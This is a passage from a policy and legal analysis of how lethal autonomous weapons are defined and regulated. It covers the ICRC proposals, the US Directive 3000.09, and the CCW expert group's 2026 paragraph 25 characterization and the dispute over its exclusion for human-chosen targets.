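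The AIV and CAVV distinguished the final selection and attack of a target from a "wider loop" of human decisions about what to attack, which weapon to use and how much harm to expect. They held that control could be meaningful if people made informed, conscious choices in this wider loop, even if nobody approved the final strike. They saw no need for a moratorium. On that view, a commander might control Harpy adequately by choosing the right area and time.

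Two groups that both asked for meaningful human control would judge the same weapon differently. CNAS (2014) quotes UNIDIR's assessment that the concept offers "an approach to the discussion" but does not settle the technical, legal, moral and regulatory questions. The concept does make the debate more useful, because states would have to discuss how much a commander must know and how long a weapon may search, instead of whether its software is sophisticated enough to count as autonomous.

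### A broad scope with narrower bans

One objection is that any definition broad enough to cover Harpy also covers mines and missile defences, which many states will not give up. As Britain argued in 2024, governments tend to see a definition as the first step towards a ban.

The critics answer that a treaty can cover a weapon without banning it. *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*, which Moyes (2019) wrote for Article 36, proposes a broad category of weapons, with bans on some and positive obligations for the rest. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that the organisation was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

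The ICRC would ban two kinds, those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict the remainder:

- They could attack only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.
- Users would have to limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they strike.
- Users could activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
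- A person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

Phalanx would probably pass most of these tests at sea, since it shoots at missiles and its crew can stop it. Near a busy port, or on land as C-RAM, the rule about civilians might restrict its use. Britain defended C-RAM in 2011 by weighing the harm to bystanders against the damage it prevents, but the ICRC's condition, read literally, does not allow such weighing. Regulating a weapon does not mean prohibiting it, but this does not fully answer the objection, because strict enough restrictions can prevent some of the uses that governments value most.

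Mines raise a different difficulty because other treaties already cover them. A July 2024 discussion draft from the GGE's chair excluded mines. Article 36 replied in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that mines fit the general description, but it acknowledged the existing rules. Those rules also give the critics a precedent for regulating very simple sensor-triggered weapons without banning the whole class. States agreed in 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal.

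Campaigners once defined the category more narrowly. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that helped to start the international debate, called for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and said that these did not yet exist. It described defences such as Phalanx as automatic, and as precursors of fully autonomous weapons. But it also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. A supervisor with only seconds to override a machine might have very little control over it, however simple the machine.

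By 2026 Human Rights Watch supported the GGE's broader working characterization, which describes LAWS by what they do. In a statement to the group, it worried that the word "identify" might narrow the characterization's scope, and it asked for explicit bans on weapons that target people and on those that inherently lack meaningful human control. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also asks for a ban on anti-personnel systems and warns that talks focused on legal compliance may neglect the broader importance of human control. The moral argument for banning weapons that target people is that such a weapon reduces a person to a few measurements and kills them on that basis. This argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and to weapons that use a crude heat sensor at least as much as to those that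 use face recognition.

States that want a treaty have mostly planned to accept a broad description now and negotiate the exact wording later. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. Article 36 suggested in 2024 that states could work out a legal definition during negotiations "if necessary". After the September session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient foundation, although it did not fully reflect the progress made. By the midpoint of the CCW's Review Conference that November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument.

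This plan lets talks begin without first settling a dispute that has lasted since 2014. But a government cannot tell what it is accepting until it sees the restrictions, which have been shrinking. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the broad description but pointed out that the July draft of the group's report did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed adding a paragraph on each. A treaty with a broad scope and few rules beyond existing law would cover Harpy but change little about how anyone may use it.

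### The lawyers' dispute over existing weapons

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that states already had autonomous weapons. Her definition covers weapons that can independently select and engage targets "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints", so a preprogrammed weapon can still be autonomous. She kept a separate automated category for simpler devices, and so disagrees with the ICRC about mines, though she agrees with it about much else. She also concluded that a complete ban is unlikely to succeed because states already use autonomous weapons with little controversy.

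Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) that the campaigners' report *Losing Humanity* confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters may still be lawful in a remote desert or on the high seas, where there may be no civilians to hit. If so, existing law can deal with the use of a weapon at the wrong time or place, and it matters little whether the weapon is called automated or autonomous.

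The ICRC agrees that a weapon's lawfulness often depends on where and how someone uses it, and most of the ICRC's proposed restrictions are limits on use. Unlike Schmitt, it doesn't think the general rules are enough. It argues that states disagree about what limits those rules already impose on autonomous weapons, and that specific rules would give commanders and developers a common answer.

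## Drawing the line at who chooses the target: fire-and-forget and loitering munitions

A third position draws the line at who chooses the particular target. The rule applies when a person supplies only an area and a type of target and the weapon finds the object itself, even if its program is simple. Weapons are exempt if a person picked out the particular ship, vehicle or radar, however sophisticated their guidance. This exempts most homing missiles, which armed forces are unwilling to give up, but still covers the Harpy loitering munition.

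### The American directive

The United States has used a version of this test since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

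The directive classes fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous, but those that lock on after launch qualify only if the crew aims and times the shot so that the seeker should find only the selected targets. The classification therefore depends partly on tactics. A missile fired at a column of tanks that the crew is tracking would be semi-autonomous, but the same missile sent to look for any tank in a valley would presumably be autonomous.

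The Pentagon's label for a weapon determines how much scrutiny it gets. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not, and some supervised defences are also exempt. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, Scharre's former co-author and by then a Pentagon official, told reporters when the 2023 version came out. Breaking Defense (2023) also quoted him calling the update "not a major policy change".

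That seems a fair description. The 2012 definition, as quoted at the time by the American science-policy group FAS, referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 one only to an "operator". The directive defines an operator as a person, so the change does not seem to loosen the definition. The update also created a senior oversight group. In an annotated copy published by CNAS (2023), Scharre noted a new requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources. He also read the text as preventing the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

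On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of a rapid revision if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

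### From a definition to a characterization

The GGE took much longer to reach a similar line. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2013 the CCW's members agreed only to discuss questions about the technology. The group made more progress once it separated describing the weapons from setting rules for them.

The draft's description is a working characterization, which, as Pakistan explained in August 2026, sets the scope of the work and does not prohibit, permit or require anything by itself. The rules come later in the text and follow the two-tier approach. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered by 42 states, called that approach "widely supported" and the draft a sufficient basis for completing the group's mandate.

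The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the characterization several times:

- In November 2024 it described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technology.
- In May 2025 he removed "identify", so that a weapon had only to select and engage a target.
- In December 2025 "identify" returned. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required that a weapon be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target.
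- In June 2026 he added an exclusion for weapons whose specific target, or group of targets, the people behind the attack had determined.

The word "identify" matters because each added function gives a state another way to argue that a weapon falls outside the definition. If an analyst helped to identify the targets, a government could say that the weapon had not performed all three functions. Norway called its acceptance of the cumulative list a big concession. It could accept the list because the text also said that a weapon was not excluded just because a person had set its target parameters. Norway considered the June exclusion a marked step back.

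### What paragraph 25 covers

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, with the agreement of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. These are the same three functions as in the December draft.

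The paragraph does not mention learning, understanding or unpredictability, so a weapon with a fixed program can qualify. Among the understandings the Chair put on record shortly before the adoption was that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The words about loss of life are part of the same capability test, so a weapon that can kill is not excluded because it only wounds people or destroys a vehicle on one occasion.

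India wanted "designed to" in place of "can", though it said this was not a red line. It distinguished its wording from "primarily designed to", which the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses and which has caused disputes. Israel also favoured a design test, arguing that it reflects a weapon's intended use, and China proposed covering only systems designed primarily to kill people. Norway replied that intent is hard to prove and that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which armies can use for various purposes. The Chair gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. The group did not adopt a design test. That was probably right, since a government could otherwise avoid the rules by describing an autonomous weapon as a device for destroying equipment.

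Under subparagraph (a), a weapon stays within the characterization even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or specific group of targets.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Brazil understood the exclusion as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons. These fly for a short time, so the operator has a fairly good idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. But the draft discussed on 31 August would also have excluded a munition that searched for its assigned target for hours or days. Brazil proposed requiring personnel to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well as the target, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

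Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. Germany wanted a broad characterization and thought Brazil's wording might help, but was still studying it. Czechia, by contrast, did not want the text to cover air defences and vehicle protection systems that have to react within seconds, and wanted to keep the distinction between setting target criteria and determining a specific target.

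The Chair tried a compromise that afternoon, adding "and the moment of engagement". Türkiye objected that personnel would then have to determine both the target and the timing, so the characterization would cover fire-and-forget and loitering munitions even when a person had chosen the target. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching a missile or torpedo at a moving target knows exactly when it will hit. Britain preferred "circumstances" for a similar reason, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The United Nations transcript of the session records all of these positions.

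India argued that limits on time and area belong among the rules later in the text. This is a reasonable way to organise a treaty, but it does not answer Brazil, because rules for autonomous weapons would not apply to a munition that the characterization had already excluded. France gave the better answer that IHL still governs any weapon outside the characterization. The remaining disagreement is over whether IHL is specific enough about long searches, which is much the same dispute as that between Schmitt and the ICRC.

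Another argument concerned the words "specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that armed forces determine groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would cancel the sentence before it, and a munition sent to hunt tanks over a wide area would be excluded. The ICRC raised the same problem and proposed "group of specific targets". Russia rejected that wording, and the Chair thought it made the word "group" superfluous.

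The Chair's recorded understanding on 4 September largely gave Pakistan and the ICRC what they wanted. Under it, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that selects which members of a category to attack remains within the characterization. When the Chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it did not dispute the point. But the understanding is a statement by the Chair, so a government could later give it little weight. It also does not address how long a weapon may spend searching for a target that a person chose.

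### Five weapons under five tests

The table applies five tests to the weapons described earlier. The entries marked "stated" come directly from the source, and the others are inferences from the wording of each test.

| Weapon | UK doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | China, 2018 | US directive, 2023 | ICRC, 2026 | Paragraph 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence mine | Automated | Outside | Outside the directive (stated) | Autonomous (stated) | Possibly covered |
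| Missile locked on before launch | Automated | Outside | Semi-autonomous (stated) | Not autonomous (stated) | Outside |
| Brimstone, given only an area and a target type | Automated | Outside | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |
| Harpy | Automated | Outside | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Automated | Outside | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Autonomous (stated) | Covered |

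All five weapons get the same answer under the British and Chinese tests, so neither test distinguishes a missile that follows one aircraft from a munition that searches for radars. The other three tests differ from one another only on mines. The entry for mines under paragraph 25 is uncertain because their triggers arguably select a target, but China wants to exclude long-standing weapons that other treaties regulate, and the paragraph allows states to exclude particular types later.

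Norway said that some delegations wanted to avoid covering close-in weapons as well as certain fire-and-forget munitions. On the Chair's reading, the exclusion exempts only the munitions. It does not exempt Phalanx, a close-in weapon, because the crew chooses a class of object and the computer picks the individual missile. Norway did not consider this a problem because it thought such defences raise no particular concern about human control and could satisfy the rules. A government that expects strict rules may be more concerned.

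Under paragraph 25, the same weapon can also be covered in one attack and not in the next. Brimstone would be covered when its operator assigned an area and a type of vehicle, but probably not when the operator aimed it at a particular vehicle. This works well enough for rules on use, but less well for rules on design or purchase, which apply before anyone knows how the army will use the missile.

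### Why area and time matter

Invented numbers can show what an operator gives up by choosing a type of target instead of an object. Suppose that every square kilometre contains 0.2 objects that fit the target profile when the search begins, and that another 0.1 enter it each hour. Over an area of *A* square kilometres and a search of *T* hours, the expected number of matching objects is:

*A* × (0.2 + 0.1 × *T*)

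For a seeker that searches one square kilometre for one minute, the expected number of matching objects besides the operator's chosen target is about 0.2, so in roughly four cases out of five there are none. The number rises to 1.1 if the weapon waits over the same area for nine hours. Searching 100 square kilometres gives about 20 in one minute and 110 in nine hours.

The chance that any single strike hits a civilian object does not necessarily rise, because it depends on the mix of civilian and military objects. But the operator has to decide in advance whether it would be lawful to hit each of the 110 objects, 90 of which are not in the area at launch.

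### Can anyone verify a target before the weapon finds it?

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the IHL duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object, not to a category. He divides it into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one with that status. In his example, knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

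If a person chooses the target, that person can complete all four tasks before launch. With Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, load the signatures and set how close a match must be, but the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and singles out the emitter. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari adds SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that learns what types of target look like before a strike and compares them with what its camera sees. SPICE-250 does a larger share of the work than Harpy. He concludes that nobody can complete the verification when such weapons are activated, and that the GGE was right to draw its line at the specific target.

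This conflicts with the ICRC's view that people must make every legal judgement before activation. Sari objects that matching sensor data to a profile is itself part of verification, so the technical work can't be separated from the legal judgement. He also points out that the ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, which only the weapon can do after activation. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

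The ICRC can partly answer this with the limits it proposes. If a weapon searches a small stretch of sea for ten minutes and only warships are there, the user has in effect checked every possible target. The user could not plausibly do that with 110 objects. Sari's position also has a drawback, because a machine may perform a verification task badly. He would delegate such a task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will do it and account for it afterwards. He also accepts that current systems cannot judge proportionality. A weapon would therefore have to return control to a person or break off whenever it predicted harm to civilians or their property, which would rule out many attacks in towns.

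His analysis also gives some support to Brazil's position. Suppose an operator picks out one army truck at a depot and sends a munition to find it, and six hours later the truck is parked beside a market. The operator chose and verified the specific object, but any judgement about harm to bystanders is out of date. A line based only on who chose the target would not take that into account.

### Weapons spread across a network

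Paragraph 25 is harder to apply when the parts of a weapon are in different places. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari took to mean parts that the weapon needs to work. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair replaced the phrase with "operating together" and said the meaning was the same.

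Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Read literally, the capability test might also cover a surveillance sensor merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack, and states might have to put it through a legal weapons review. He is unsure whether the group intended that. CSIS, by contrast, wants broader coverage, with the American definition treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

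The exclusion has the same problem. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it in a few seconds, the officer has arguably determined the specific target, so the exclusion would cover the weapon that strikes it. Sharkey's concern about people accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it would remain.

### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had sought a mandate to negotiate a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. "Elaborate" is vaguer, although the UN has used it for drafting treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later.

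Overton (2026) emphasised in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that governments had still not agreed on binding rules after 13 years of talks. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, and the consensus rule allows it to insist on this. Paragraph 25 is open to revision, so states can revisit the exclusion and the question of how long a weapon may search.
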